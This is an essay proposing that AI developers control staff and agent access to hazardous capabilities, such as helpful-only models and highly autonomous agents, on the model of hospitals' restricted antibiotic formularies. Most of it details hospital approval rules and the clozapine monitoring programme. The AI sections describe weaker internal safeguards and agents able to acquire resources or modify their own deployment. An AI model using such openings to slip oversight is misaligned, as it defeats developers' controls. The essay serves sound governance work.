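# Tiered authorization of AI capabilities on the model of restricted hospital formularies

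## Hospital formularies and the idea of applying them to AI

A hospital formulary is the list of drugs a hospital keeps available, together with the policies that govern their use. Any qualified doctor can order most of these drugs, but the pharmacy releases the restricted ones only when the order meets stated conditions.

A teaching hospital in Little Rock restricts the use of cefiderocol, an antibiotic of last resort. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *Restricted Antimicrobials (Prior Authorization MS.4.35)* lists 25 medicines, including cefiderocol and colistin, as "NOT released until approval granted". Doctors request approval by calling a dedicated line, 614-BUGS, and it must come from the hospital's antimicrobial stewardship team or from an infectious disease consultation.

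"Last resort" is close to a technical term for antibiotics. The World Health Organization's *Antibiotics groups*, part of its work on essential medicines, places the antibiotic cefiderocol in a Reserve group, meant for highly specific patients when every alternative has failed or is unsuitable.

Hospitals differ in what happens while the doctor seeks approval. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Restricted ABX Policy and Procedure* requires approval around the clock for the top category of drugs, and the pharmacist on duty has to verify it. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Protected Antimicrobials* is more lenient. If the pharmacist cannot tell whether the doctor has approval, the order stays active for 24 hours while the team seeks it, and then stops. One exception is an immune globulin against cytomegalovirus, which stays in the pharmacy until approval comes.

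Conditions often depend on the indication, the medical problem or purpose for which a doctor gives a drug. A Nebraska doctor can order the antibiotic daptomycin for a skin infection without asking anyone, because US regulators have approved it for that use. For an unapproved use, the doctor needs the agreement of an infectious disease specialist.

The people who decide such requests usually belong to the hospital's stewardship programme, a team of infectious disease doctors and pharmacists that oversees antibiotic use. Guidance for hospitals from the CDC, the US public health agency, makes one or two leaders, such as a physician and a pharmacist, responsible for the programme's results. The team can require approval before the pharmacy dispenses a drug (preauthorization), or it can review prescriptions after treatment begins and advise the prescriber (audit and feedback). It also tracks prescribing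 and resistance, and reports the figures to prescribers and hospital leadership.

### The committee behind the list

A stewardship team enforces restrictions on antibiotics, but the pharmacy and therapeutics committee has authority over the formulary as a whole. This medical staff committee decides which drugs the hospital lists and on what conditions. The *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021), written for the professional society for hospital pharmacists, is the standard American account of how the committee should work. The voting members may include doctors, other prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and administrators. Where one committee serves several hospitals, each hospital needs a fair share of the votes. The leadership of the medical staff gives final approval to the committee's policies.

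Drug companies have an interest in what the committee decides, so under the guidelines voting members should declare any conflicts of interest. Some hospitals keep people with conflicts off the committee, while others let them discuss the item concerned but not vote on it. A doctor who asks the committee to add a drug should also disclose any financial relationship with its maker and write the application without the company's help.

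Ciccarello and colleagues also want every committee to have a process for appeals against its decisions, though they do not describe how one should run. They say more about exceptions. Unlike an appeal, which challenges the rule itself, an exception allows one patient to get a drug they need, for example because of an allergy or because the listed alternative has failed. The committee should then review the record of exceptions for trends, which can help it judge whether the list is right.

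Drugs remain subject to review after they are listed. The guidelines call for regular policy reviews, for example yearly, and periodic reviews of whole classes of drugs. The actual use of a newly listed drug should be checked 6 to 12 months after listing, especially if the drug could be misused or cause adverse effects. A serious new safety concern can trigger an expedited review.

UCSF Health's *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* describes the committee at the University of California, San Francisco hospitals. Its 15 voting members serve two-year terms, file disclosure forms every year and meet monthly. Any clinician may request a new drug, but company representatives may not. The charter describes no appeals procedure. A motion needs the approval of one-third of the committee, so as few as five votes can send a recommendation to the executive board above it.

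The charter defines a restricted drug as one that doctors may prescribe within limits the committee has set in advance, by prescriber, diagnosis or area of the hospital. Use outside those limits counts as non-formulary, as though the drug were not on the list. In effect, the committee lists the drug for particular uses, so the same drug can be an ordinary order for one patient and a special request for another.

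### From military drug lists to policy systems

Formularies began as rudimentary drug lists. According to Ciccarello and colleagues, the American military was drawing them up as early as the Revolutionary War, and hospitals adopted them more widely in the 1950s. In the 1960s, hospitals began to let pharmacists supply a generic equivalent when a doctor had ordered a brand, provided the doctor had consented in advance. This raised legal questions, and the pharmacists' and hospitals' associations issued joint statements on the legality of formularies.

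In 1965 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began requiring hospitals to have a formulary to be eligible for payment, and the main hospital accreditor began requiring an active pharmacy and therapeutics committee. These requirements had a modest effect on practice at first, because most formularies were still only lists of what the pharmacy stocked. Published evidence that a well-designed formulary had clinical and economic value did not emerge until the 1980s.

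A modern formulary is both a list of drugs and a set of policies. The hospital builds those policies into the electronic record, so a doctor sees a restriction when ordering a drug. VerifiedRx's *Beyond the formulary* (2025), a podcast episode on an expert panel's findings, describes committees that once served a single hospital and now govern drug use across whole health systems.

### Why hospitals restrict drugs

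Hospitals restrict some drugs because they are dangerous in the wrong setting. Ciccarello and colleagues give the example of neuromuscular blockers, which paralyse muscles, including those used for breathing. A hospital may confine these drugs to operating rooms and critical care, where staff have the equipment and training to use them safely. For much the same reason, it may let only oncologists order chemotherapy. Hospitals may also restrict drugs because of their cost. If the committee has judged that a costly drug has little or no role at the hospital, a doctor who still wants it may have to persuade the medical director. In a shortage, the committee can set criteria for which patients get the remaining supply.

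A course of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria but spares resistant ones, which then have room to multiply. The survivors can spread on hands and equipment to other patients, who may then catch an infection that the drug no longer treats. Ciccarello and colleagues therefore treat antibiotic overuse as a danger to other patients and the public, as well as to the person taking the drugs.

A toxic drug endangers the same patient it may help, so the doctor can weigh the risk against the benefit for that patient. With a last-resort antibiotic, the patient gets most of the benefit, but much of the harm from the drug's lost effectiveness falls on people the doctor will never meet. Economists call this an externality. A conscientious doctor who thinks only of the current patient will therefore tend to use more of the drug than is good for patients as a whole. Better training can't fully correct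 this, because the doctor hasn't misjudged what the patient needs.

So there is a case for giving a say to someone whose job is to think about future patients. That person can also be wrong, because a specialist on the telephone knows less about the patient than the doctor who is calling. Refusing or delaying a request can also do harm.

### Capabilities, agents and internal use

Companies that develop AI also control capabilities that are valuable in some hands and hazardous in others. An AI capability is something an AI system can do for a user, given its training, safeguards, tools and computing power. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window may be of little use to someone attacking a computer network, but the same model may be much more useful to that person once it can run code for hours.

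An AI system's capabilities are separate from what its developer permits it to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) illustrates this with a system that might have the technical access to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish any. A formulary works mainly by controlling permission, and it leaves the drug's properties unchanged.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Agents vary widely in autonomy, which Toh and Jain (2026) divide into five levels in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A level 0 system only responds to prompts. A level 1 system uses tools within a single turn, with a human confirming, and a level 2 system carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. A level 3 system works for extended periods with delegated authority to act in the outside world. A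 level 4 system can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment. Toh and Jain would control the top two levels more tightly than a system's ability alone would suggest because, they argue, autonomy multiplies the consequences of any one misuse or malfunction.

AI companies use much of this power internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. A public chatbot has content filters, usage limits and training to refuse harmful requests, but these safeguards are often weaker inside the company. Staff may work with a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, because research sometimes requires a model that will comply with any request. Internal systems may also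 read the company's private code, launch training runs and use other AI systems.

Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could use such a system to cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction. They add that outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because internal use doesn't generate the user reports and press coverage that a public product does. The resemblance to the antibiotic case is fairly clear, since the researcher who wants the unrestricted model benefits from it while people outside the organization bear much of the risk.

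### The proposal

The idea is that an AI developer would keep a formulary for its own staff and agents, listing the capabilities that could do serious harm and the conditions for using each one, such as the purposes that justify it and the safeguards that must be in place. Each entry would name who may approve a request. The approver would issue a grant, a recorded permission for a named requester to use a capability for a stated purpose and time. For instance, a researcher testing a model's defences against weapons questions might receive a helpful-only model for two weeks, for that work only. Someone other than the requester would monitor the use, and a committee would review the entries on a schedule and change them as evidence came in.

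### How far anyone has taken the comparison

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for authorizing AI capabilities in tiers, as restricted hospital formularies do for drugs. Existing comparisons with pharmacy are brief and mostly concern hospitals deciding which AI tools their clinicians may use.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a society of American surgeons, comes closest to applying the formulary idea to AI. A short section headed "Institutional AI formulary and oversight" proposes that a senior officer in each institution vet AI models, monitor their performance and phase out the poor ones. It compares oversight at the point of care to hospital pharmacists' monitoring of drug use. The word "formulary" does not appear again after the heading, and the section contains no entries, criteria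 or approval procedure.

AI Health Pulse, a consultant's newsletter, proposes something closer to a real formulary entry. It recommends that hospitals admit an AI tool conditionally, with monitored accounts, a written list of permitted and prohibited tasks, and a review date. The newsletter argues by analogy and offers no evidence that the arrangement works for AI, and its author sells advice on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) sorts the functions of AI in pharmacy by clinical risk, a related idea about patient care.

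Writers on AI policy have also borrowed from medicine, but generally from its regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what lessons the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers for overseeing large AI models. An FDA-style regime governs whether a company may put a product on the market, while a hospital committee later decides what the hospital's own staff may do with a product the hospital already has. A developer's internal controls are closer to the hospital committee's decisions.

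One difficulty with the FDA comparison also applies to the formulary model. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* notes that regulators can test a drug against an agreed end point, whereas an AI system that performs well in controlled conditions may fail in the real world. A formulary committee relies on the same kind of drug evidence when it approves an indication, and a committee for AI capabilities would have less evidence of that kind.

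In AI, the idea of controlling access by person and purpose predates any mention of formularies. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) described controls over who can use an AI system, for what purpose and with which capabilities, and observed that a developer could vet users instead of altering the model. Toh and Jain build on that work by proposing three tiers of access that regulators or a standards body would administer. Their tiers classify whole systems and apply to users downstream of the developer, so they do not address what an employee with access to everything should be able to switch on. On the technical side, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers keeping one version of a model with a dangerous capability and another without it, and letting only reviewed users reach the first, but describes access control in AI as "still an emerging area".

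## How a hospital attaches conditions to a drug

A hospital can restrict an antibiotic by making it unavailable, limiting it to certain indications, or requiring approval from someone with authority, according to Guideline Central, which publishes pocket versions of medical guidelines. Many of the lists that hospitals post online combine the last two restrictions, as Nebraska's does for daptomycin.

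Public Health Ontario's *Antimicrobial Stewardship Strategy*, a 2016 guide for hospitals in the Canadian province, describes restrictions by indication, by prescriber, by service or ward, and by patient population. Hospitals also restrict drugs by duration. A typical entry combines several of these conditions, but they depend on different facts, and a hospital has to check them in different ways.

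### Five kinds of condition

A hospital can restrict a drug by indication, the reason for giving it. At Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a doctor can order rifampin for tuberculosis without approval but needs approval for any other use, according to UCSF's *ZSFG Restricted Antimicrobials*. The pharmacist often has to rely on the doctor's stated indication, and some doctors misstate it to get the drug. A hospital can ask for evidence instead. In New York, Montefiore Medical Center's *Restricted Drugs Policy, Antibiotic Restrictions* (1976, last revised December 2023) requires approval for the influenza drug oseltamivir when the patient has no positive influenza test.

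A condition on the prescriber limits who may sign the order. *The impact of pharmacist-led antimicrobial stewardship program on antibiotic use* describes a Chinese county hospital where a doctor's position determines which classes of antibiotic that doctor may prescribe. The ordering software triggers a review when someone orders outside their authority. Software can check this condition easily because the doctor has already logged in. A surgeon without authority to prescribe a drug has to get a specialist to order it. This differs from preauthorization, in which the surgeon orders the drug and a specialist agrees.

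Ward conditions depend on where the patient is. Vanderbilt University Medical Center restricts the broad-spectrum antibiotics meropenem and ertapenem, but doctors in intensive care may use them freely for the first 72 hours. Location is a rough measure of how sick a patient is, and it can be wrong, for example when a very sick patient is still waiting in the emergency department for a bed. Vanderbilt therefore extends the meropenem exemption to emergency patients who already have intensive-care admission orders. A hospital can also use a ward condition to tighten control in particular units. On two of Montefiore's campuses, doctors need approval for piperacillin/tazobactam, another broad-spectrum antibiotic, only if the patient is in the emergency room or on vascular surgery.

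A patient-group condition depends on a feature of the patient, such as age, a transplant or HIV. At Montefiore, doctors can give the antifungal fluconazole to patients with HIV without approval, on any ward and for any fungal infection. The hospital's separate list for children restricts intravenous clindamycin and metronidazole, neither of which is on the adult list.

Duration conditions limit how long treatment can continue before someone must reauthorize it. *Impact of an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* describes a hospital where an automatic stop order required doctors to renew the authorization for restricted antibiotics every three days. A pharmacist can check the other four conditions when the order arrives, although a patient who leaves intensive care may lose an exemption that applied there. To enforce a duration condition, the hospital has to track the time and have a person or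 a program act when it runs out.

In many entries, the restriction also depends on the dose or route. Montefiore lets doctors order the antibiotic ceftriaxone freely up to 2 grams a day, and San Francisco General exempts several drugs from restriction when doctors use them in the eye. Hospitals also require laboratory monitoring for some drugs.

### How conditions combine in one entry

Montefiore's doctors normally need approval and an infectious disease consultation to use posaconazole, an antifungal. They need neither when using it to prevent infection in certain patients with very weak immune systems. These include patients on chemotherapy for acute myeloid leukaemia whose neutrophils, the white cells that fight infection, have fallen below 500 per microlitre. They also include recipients of donor stem cells who have graft-versus-host disease or are taking high-dose steroids. For the leukaemia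 patients, the exemption requires a specific indication, patient group and laboratory result. If one of these patients already has a fungal infection, the normal requirements apply.

The entry for cefepime, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, adds conditions of place and time. On a general ward at Montefiore's Moses campus, a doctor treating an adult with pneumonia during the day needs approval before the first dose. In critical care on the same campus, the doctor would not need approval at all. At the Wakefield campus, the doctor could give cefepime for 72 hours before needing approval. On every campus, the first dose needs no approval if the doctor orders it through the protocol for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

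The drug and the infection are the same in all these cases, so a doctor who knows both could still get the rule wrong. Public Health Ontario suggests building the criteria into the ordering software, along with recommendations for alternative drugs.

### Tier systems

Many hospitals sort their drugs into a few tiers so that one rule covers each tier. Monash Health's *Changes to the traffic light restriction system for antimicrobials* describes a Melbourne hospital network's colour scheme. Western Health's *Medications* (2023), an ordering guide from another Melbourne network, sets out two tiers of restriction. Montefiore has three numbered categories for adults.

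| Hospital | Tier | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monash Health | Green | No approval | No approval |
| Monash Health | Orange | Approval only for unlisted indications | No approval |
| Monash Health | Red | Approval before use | No approval |
| Monash Health | Red starred | Approval before use | Approval before use |
| Western Health | Restricted | Approval after 72 hours | Same as by day |
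| Western Health | Highly restricted | Approval before first dose | Same as by day |
| Montefiore | Category III | Approval before use | One or two doses without approval |
| Montefiore | Category II | Approval before use, and a consultation within 24 hours | One or two doses without approval, and a consultation within 24 hours |
| Montefiore | Category I | Approval before use, and a consultation within 24 hours | Same as by day |

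Much of the difference between these systems is in their rules for nights. Monash Health's approval hotline runs from 8am to 5pm, and a doctor needs approval for an ordinary red drug only during those hours. When Monash Health moved the hotline's closing time from 8pm to 5pm, it also created the red starred class for highly specialised drugs. After hours, a doctor who wants one of these drugs has to contact the infectious disease registrar on call. Montefiore's daytime rules for adults apply from 8am to 10pm.

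For drugs in Categories I and II, Montefiore requires an infectious disease specialist's approval and a formal consultation, in which the specialist assesses the patient. Category III drugs require only the approval.

Vanderbilt restricts 27 drugs on a single list without tiers and makes exceptions, including the one for intensive care. Its restrictions on some antifungals do not apply when doctors use the drugs to prevent infection under the hospital's transplant protocols. Drugs in pre-approved order sets, such as those for surgery, are also exempt.

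Intensive care staff at Western Health instead enter a generic approval code, such as ICU-0806-04 for four days from 8 June, so doctors do not need to make a separate request for each patient. The code expires on the coming Monday or Thursday, or on a date that the intensive care and infectious disease doctors have set at their weekly meeting.

Tier names can mislead anyone comparing hospitals. *Impact of Antibiotic Authorisation at Three Provincial Hospitals in Thailand* describes a "restricted" class that needs approval before the first dose, and a "controlled" class that any doctor can prescribe for up to five days. Western Health's "restricted" drugs resemble the Thai "controlled" ones.

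### One order from entry to renewal

Suppose a doctor at Montefiore orders meropenem, a Category II drug, at three o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon for an adult on an ordinary ward. The doctor contacts the infectious disease or stewardship specialist on call, and they discuss the best treatment for the patient. The specialist can stop the order by withholding approval. A specialist who approves the order writes a note in the electronic record or phones the pharmacy. The approval covers a particular dose, route, frequency and duration.

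Who gives approval can depend on the time of day. On weekdays at San Francisco General, an infectious disease pharmacist gives approval until 4.30pm, then a fellow (a doctor training in infectious disease) takes over until 8pm. After that, the pharmacy releases overnight doses pending approval the next day.

At Montefiore, a pharmacist also has to verify the order and can't do so without the specialist's approval. If there is none, the pharmacist phones the doctor to explain. A doctor who has tried for an hour to reach a specialist can call the pharmacy and ask for two doses. Under the policy, pharmacists must wait for that call before sending the doses. The next morning, the pharmacy gives the specialists a list of these cases to follow up.

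Once approval arrives, the pharmacist changes the order to match it. If the doctor asked for ten days and the specialist approved three, the pharmacist enters three and sends the doses to the ward. A specialist must then consult on the patient within 24 hours of the first dose. The doctor's team must make sure the approval lasts until the consultation is complete, or the patient may miss doses.

A doctor needs new approval to continue a drug beyond the approved period. Montefiore also treats a higher dose, more frequent doses, or a switch from oral to injected treatment as a new order. Its list of such changes doesn't include lowering the dose or stopping early, so a doctor can apparently do either without asking anyone.

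Western Health uses software to enforce the expiry of drug approvals. A doctor can start a drug in the restricted tier by entering only an indication. The software reminds staff to review the treatment after 48 hours and blocks further doses at 72 hours. To continue, the doctor has to consult an infectious disease specialist and enter the specialist's name, an approval number and an expiry date. The approval ends at 7.30am on that date.

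A nurse who tries to give a dose after the approval expires sees an alert. The alert looks like a pharmacy rejection because the software uses the same function for both, but Western Health's guide for nurses explains that no pharmacist has rejected the order. An automatic block is hard to overlook but can delay a dose the patient needs, so the ordering guide advises doctors to call before the approval runs out. Monash Health relies more on its staff, who are supposed to check a drug's colour before they prescribe, supply or administer it.

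### A permitted prescriber with an unlisted indication

Suppose an entry names infectious disease specialists as permitted prescribers and lists the infections the drug may treat. A specialist orders the drug for an infection not on the list. The pharmacist should hold the order if the entry requires both conditions, and release the drug if either one is enough.

Hospitals do not always make clear which they mean. Memorial, an American hospital, restricts ceftazidime/avibactam, an antibiotic for highly resistant infections, to "Infectious Diseases Service and cases that meet the following criteria". By itself, this wording could mean either that specialists may use the drug as they see fit and other doctors only in the listed cases, or that only specialists may order it, and only in those cases. The first reading is probably right, because for the older drug ceftazidime, Memorial lists the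 specialist service and the permitted indication as separate items, and then substitutes cefepime for "all other orders".

Other policies deal with unlisted uses directly. *Guidelines for Restricted Antimicrobials* (2019), a policy posted by the University of Rhode Island, requires approval from the infectious disease consultation team for any use outside an approved indication. The pharmacist checks the reason on the order and contacts the prescriber if that reason is not approved. A pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber dispenses a limited supply. At Monash Health, a doctor who wants to use an orange drug for an unlisted indication calls the hotline. Northwestern Medicine's *Restriction Criteria for Antimicrobial Use* states only that use outside the criteria "may be subject to review".

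Whether a specialist's own request for a restricted drug needs a second review depends on why the committee restricted the drug. If the drug is difficult to use safely, the specialist's training may be enough to justify releasing it. Training matters less if the committee wants to preserve the drug for future patients, because a skilled doctor's prescription also contributes to resistance. In that case a second specialist should review the request, which may be hard to arrange in a hospital with only one or two infectious disease doctors.

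### How committees choose which drugs to restrict

Besides danger, cost and resistance, Public Health Ontario gives three reasons to restrict an antimicrobial. Doctors may overuse or misuse it, the hospital may need to reserve it for infections that resist many drugs, or it may be broad-spectrum, meaning it acts on many kinds of bacteria.

The stewardship programme or an antimicrobial subcommittee usually drafts the restrictions, and the pharmacy and therapeutics committee approves them. Floyd, a hospital system in Georgia, follows much the same procedure. Floyd says it restricts drugs to keep them for resistant infections and for patients who cannot take the usual ones, and to limit resistance and serious adverse effects.

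Some hospitals also restrict a drug because it is new. *Targeting antimicrobial restriction*, a study from the university hospital in Salzburg, argues that limits on newly marketed drugs help prevent resistance from the outset. A committee can loosen a rule later, once doctors know the drug better.

A committee with a list of reasons for restricting drugs must still decide how much weight to give each one. *The Economic Impact of Starting, Stopping, and Restarting an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* describes a hospital that chose its restricted drugs mainly by cost, difficulty of dosing, toxicity and novelty. It gives the aminoglycosides, a class of antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing, as an example of toxic drugs. The hospital restricted two of them, amikacin and tobramycin, but not a third, gentamicin. Gentamicin carries similar risks, so toxicity alone can't explain the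 choice.

Committees also revise their rules. Montefiore's policy dates from 1976 and records 25 revisions since 2000, 20 of them since May 2015. A doctor who learned the rules a few years ago may well have some of them wrong.

### The Access, Watch and Reserve groups

Cefiderocol is in the Reserve group of the World Health Organization's AWaRe (Access, Watch, Reserve) classification, which hospitals in any country can use. An expert committee updates the classification every two years. WHO published the current edition in September 2025 as part of *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025*.

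CIDRAP's *WHO revises essential drug list to battle antibiotic resistance*, a news report on the original 2017 version, explains how the other two groups differ from Reserve. Access antibiotics, such as amoxicillin, should be available at all times for a wide range of infections. Watch antibiotics, such as ciprofloxacin, are first or second choices for a small number of infections.

A separate advisory group on AWaRe evaluated the antibiotic applications before the expert committee met in May 2025. According to WHO, the resulting changes cover 25 entries. Only one, the combination of aztreonam and avibactam, went into Reserve. Fourteen, all of them drug combinations, went under a further label, "Not recommended".

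WHO intends the classification for monitoring antibiotic use and setting targets, so a Reserve label does not oblige a hospital to require approval. *Cross-sectional survey to assess the status of antimicrobial stewardship programs* covered 57 public hospitals in Chile, all of which nonetheless required preauthorization for Reserve antibiotics. The share of hospitals requiring it for Watch antibiotics ranged from 4.4% for oral erythromycin to 82% for meropenem. The Watch group seems too broad for a single hospital rule, and Montefiore also divides it, with meropenem in Category II and ciprofloxacin in Category III.

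Hospitals can also use the groups earlier, when they decide which antibiotics to stock. *The role of medicines and therapeutics committees structure*, a study of hospitals in Uganda, quotes an informant who said that all antibacterials there are assessed against the AWaRe criteria before selection.

GARDP (2025), a non-profit partnership that develops antibiotics, told the expert committee that the definition of the Reserve group is based only on a drug's activity against multidrug-resistant bacteria. It asked for a definition that better reflects how doctors treat patients. GARDP has an interest in how WHO classifies antibiotics, but a drug's activity in the laboratory does not determine which patients should get it, and a hospital using the groups still has to write its own conditions.

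### How common each design is

The best recent figures on American practice come from children's hospitals. Manice, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, surveyed 82 programmes between March and June 2023, and 62 responded. Of those, 49 (79%) required preauthorization, or approval in advance, for at least some drugs, and 94% used audit and feedback. Only 5% called preauthorization their predominant strategy, while 53% named audit and feedback and 42% described a hybrid.

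Among programmes that used preauthorization, 92% required it for at least one carbapenem, the class that includes meropenem, and 88% required it for at least one cephalosporin. Of those restricting any cephalosporin, 95% required approval for the newest combinations, such as ceftazidime/avibactam, but only 23% required it for cefepime. Of the programmes that reviewed cephalosporin prescriptions after treatment had begun, however, 88% included cefepime.

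Formal consultations like Montefiore's were less common than simple approval. Six programmes (14%) required a consultation for every approval and 19 (43%) for some. At 30 of the 49 programmes that required preauthorization, doctors could start a restricted drug overnight without it, but needed authorization to continue. The programmes are all at children's hospitals in a collaborative devoted to better prescribing, so the figures may overstate how much control an ordinary hospital has.

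Manice and colleagues did not report how many programmes restrict drugs by ward, indication or prescriber, but *Survey of Antibiotic Control Policies in University-Affiliated Teaching Institutions* did in 1996. Of the 48 American academic hospitals that responded, 69% restricted drugs by service or unit, 69% by indication, and 60% to the infectious disease service. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many of the hospitals were already combining conditions.

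## Monitoring as a condition of supply

For some restricted drugs, the pharmacy keeps supplying the drug only if someone records test results or follow-up throughout treatment. A specialist can renew an expired approval on judgement alone, but for these drugs the patient must also have had the test.

In the United States, many rules of this kind are national. Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, in *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2013), trace them to a 2007 law. It lets the FDA require the manufacturer of a drug with a severe risk to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, so that the drug can still reach the patients it would help. As of May 2023, 63 drugs or drug classes had one, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. All but a few go beyond leaflets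 and letters. They may require doctors and pharmacies to be certified, patients to join a registry, or pharmacists to see evidence of a blood test or of birth control before dispensing.

Manufacturers run the programmes, and hospitals have to adopt the requirements, as *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* explains. A hospital committee can loosen its own restrictions but not these requirements, so it has to include them in the drug's formulary entry. Under the programme for the antipsychotic clozapine, for example, each hospital pharmacy had to name a representative to pass a knowledge test and enrol the pharmacy. The hospital needed the programme's authorization only before a patient's first dose, while a community pharmacy needed it for every prescription.

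### Protecting the patient and checking the prescriber

Monitoring can protect the patient directly. A blood test does this if the result reaches the doctor in time to change the treatment, even if nobody else sees it.

Monitoring can also check the prescriber, but only if the evidence reaches someone else, such as a pharmacist or a regulator, who can refuse the drug or withdraw the doctor's right to prescribe it. Logs of how a company's staff use AI would mainly serve this purpose.

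Under the clozapine rules, the blood count protected the patient, and the form reporting it to a national database let others check that the doctor had ordered it. The form could protect patients too, but only if it led doctors to test more often or act on results they would otherwise have missed. It also created a new risk that a patient with a good blood count would go without the drug because nobody had sent in the form.

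### Clozapine and the blood count

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that persists despite other treatment. In the trial that supported its approval, 30% of patients responded to it, against 4% on the comparison drug, according to FDA's (2024) briefing for its outside advisers.

The drug can also cause severe neutropenia, a fall in neutrophils to below 500 per microlitre of blood, which leaves the patient vulnerable to fatal infections. When clozapine reached the American market in 1989, the estimated risk in the first year of treatment was 1.3%. Of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly testing in place, 3% of cases (19 of 585) had been fatal.

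The FDA takes this fall as evidence that testing prevents deaths. Testing probably does, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect because doctors became better at treating neutropenia over the same period. Frequent testing also finds cases that would have cleared up unnoticed, and counting them lowers the proportion of cases that are fatal without preventing any deaths.

From the start, patients could get clozapine only if they had regular blood tests. The original rule required weekly counts throughout treatment. After the FDA relaxed it in 1998 and 2005, counts were weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. This schedule follows the risk fairly closely. FDA (2024), in a study with the Department of Veterans Affairs, followed 6,488 new users and found that the danger was greatest in the first three months. About 0.4% developed severe neutropenia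 within a year. A review of medical records found that clozapine's effect on neutrophils had definitely caused one death and may have contributed to another.

In 2015 the FDA merged six manufacturers' separate schemes into a single REMS. As designed, it worked like this:

1. The doctor and the pharmacy obtained certification, and the doctor enrolled the patient with a first blood count.
2. The doctor ordered further counts on schedule and reported them to the programme.
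3. Before each outpatient supply, the pharmacist requested authorization. The programme issued it only if the certifications were in order and the patient's latest count was both recent and high enough.
4. If the count was too low, the doctor could still continue treatment by recording that the benefits outweighed the risk.

### What the clozapine programme cost

From the start, the new system's website had technical faults, callers waited a long time for help, and many patients had their treatment disrupted. The FDA responded by letting pharmacies dispense clozapine without all the required checks. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would be refused the drug if the system required a current count, though many of them may have had an acceptable count that nobody had entered.

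The FDA therefore never enforced that part of the rule. It began enforcing certification in 2019, but when a new contractor took over in November 2021, every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to register again. This disrupted treatment for many patients a second time, and the FDA suspended the checks once more.

The programme also allowed exceptions. A pharmacist who had a current, acceptable count could dispense the drug even if the doctor's monthly form was overdue, up to three times a year for each outpatient. In a correction to its briefing, FDA (2024) reported that this exception and a similar one for patients not yet enrolled had given 64,208 patients access to clozapine. Because these patients received the drug, the figure measures how often the paperwork would have blocked access, not how many people went untreated.

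The number of patients who never started is harder to estimate. About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while FDA estimates that between 814,000 and 1.2 million meet the criteria for treatment-resistant schizophrenia. The programme can't account for all of that gap, because clozapine can also cause seizures and inflammation of the heart, and many patients have trouble seeing a psychiatrist. The number of patients receiving clozapine stayed fairly stable between 2016 and 2023, through several changes in enforcement. However, national totals would not show when one patient's treatment was interrupted for a week or two, which is dangerous because stopping clozapine abruptly can bring psychosis back.

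The threshold itself could also exclude people. Some people, including many of African descent, have naturally low neutrophil counts that do them no harm. Until the FDA set separate limits for them in 2015, many African Americans could not start or continue clozapine because their normal counts were below the required minimum.

In a survey answered by 196 doctors who prescribed clozapine, 60% reported frequent delays because of the required blood tests, but 68% thought the testing requirement did more good than harm. The survey left out doctors who had avoided clozapine altogether, perhaps because of the programme.

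### Whether reporting led to more testing

By the programme's own figures, from April 2022 more than 90% of patients whose doctors sent in forms had the expected number of counts. But pharmacies could dispense without a form, so these figures left out patients whose doctors were not taking part.

Insurance claims showed poorer compliance. In a study of 62,003 new courses of clozapine, only 63% of patients had a blood count in the month before starting. During the first six months, when the schedule calls for about four tests a month, the median was 2.1. Claims miss some tests, particularly those done in hospital, so the true rate was probably higher. Compliance was better among veterans. Of those who stayed on clozapine for at least 26 weeks, 72% had 21 or more tests in that time. The veterans' health system has its own clozapine registry and provides a patient's care within one organisation,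 either of which might explain the difference.

The registry was also meant to show what happened to patients who developed neutropenia. Doctors reported 709 such cases over two reporting periods, but the programme obtained an outcome for only seven. Staff also entered some neutrophil counts in the wrong units. Laboratories often express a count of 8,000 as 8, in thousands, and when staff typed "8" into the form, the system recorded a patient with almost no neutrophils. In the first period after the 2021 changes, 5,467 patients appeared to have severe neutropenia, compared with no more than 241 in any earlier report.

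The FDA concluded that it could not determine how much the programme had reduced the risk, partly because the programme had never operated in full. The lack of a demonstrated benefit therefore doesn't prove that a working version would have had none.

### The decision to end it

In November 2024 the FDA put the question to a joint meeting of two advisory committees. They voted 14 to 1 that reporting and verifying blood counts through the programme was unnecessary for safe use, and 14 to 1 against the training requirement. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), the majority thought the rules obstructed access without adding much safety, and pointed out that doctors already monitor patients on other dangerous drugs without such a system. *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (Psychiatric News, 2024) reports that one panellist,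 the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach".

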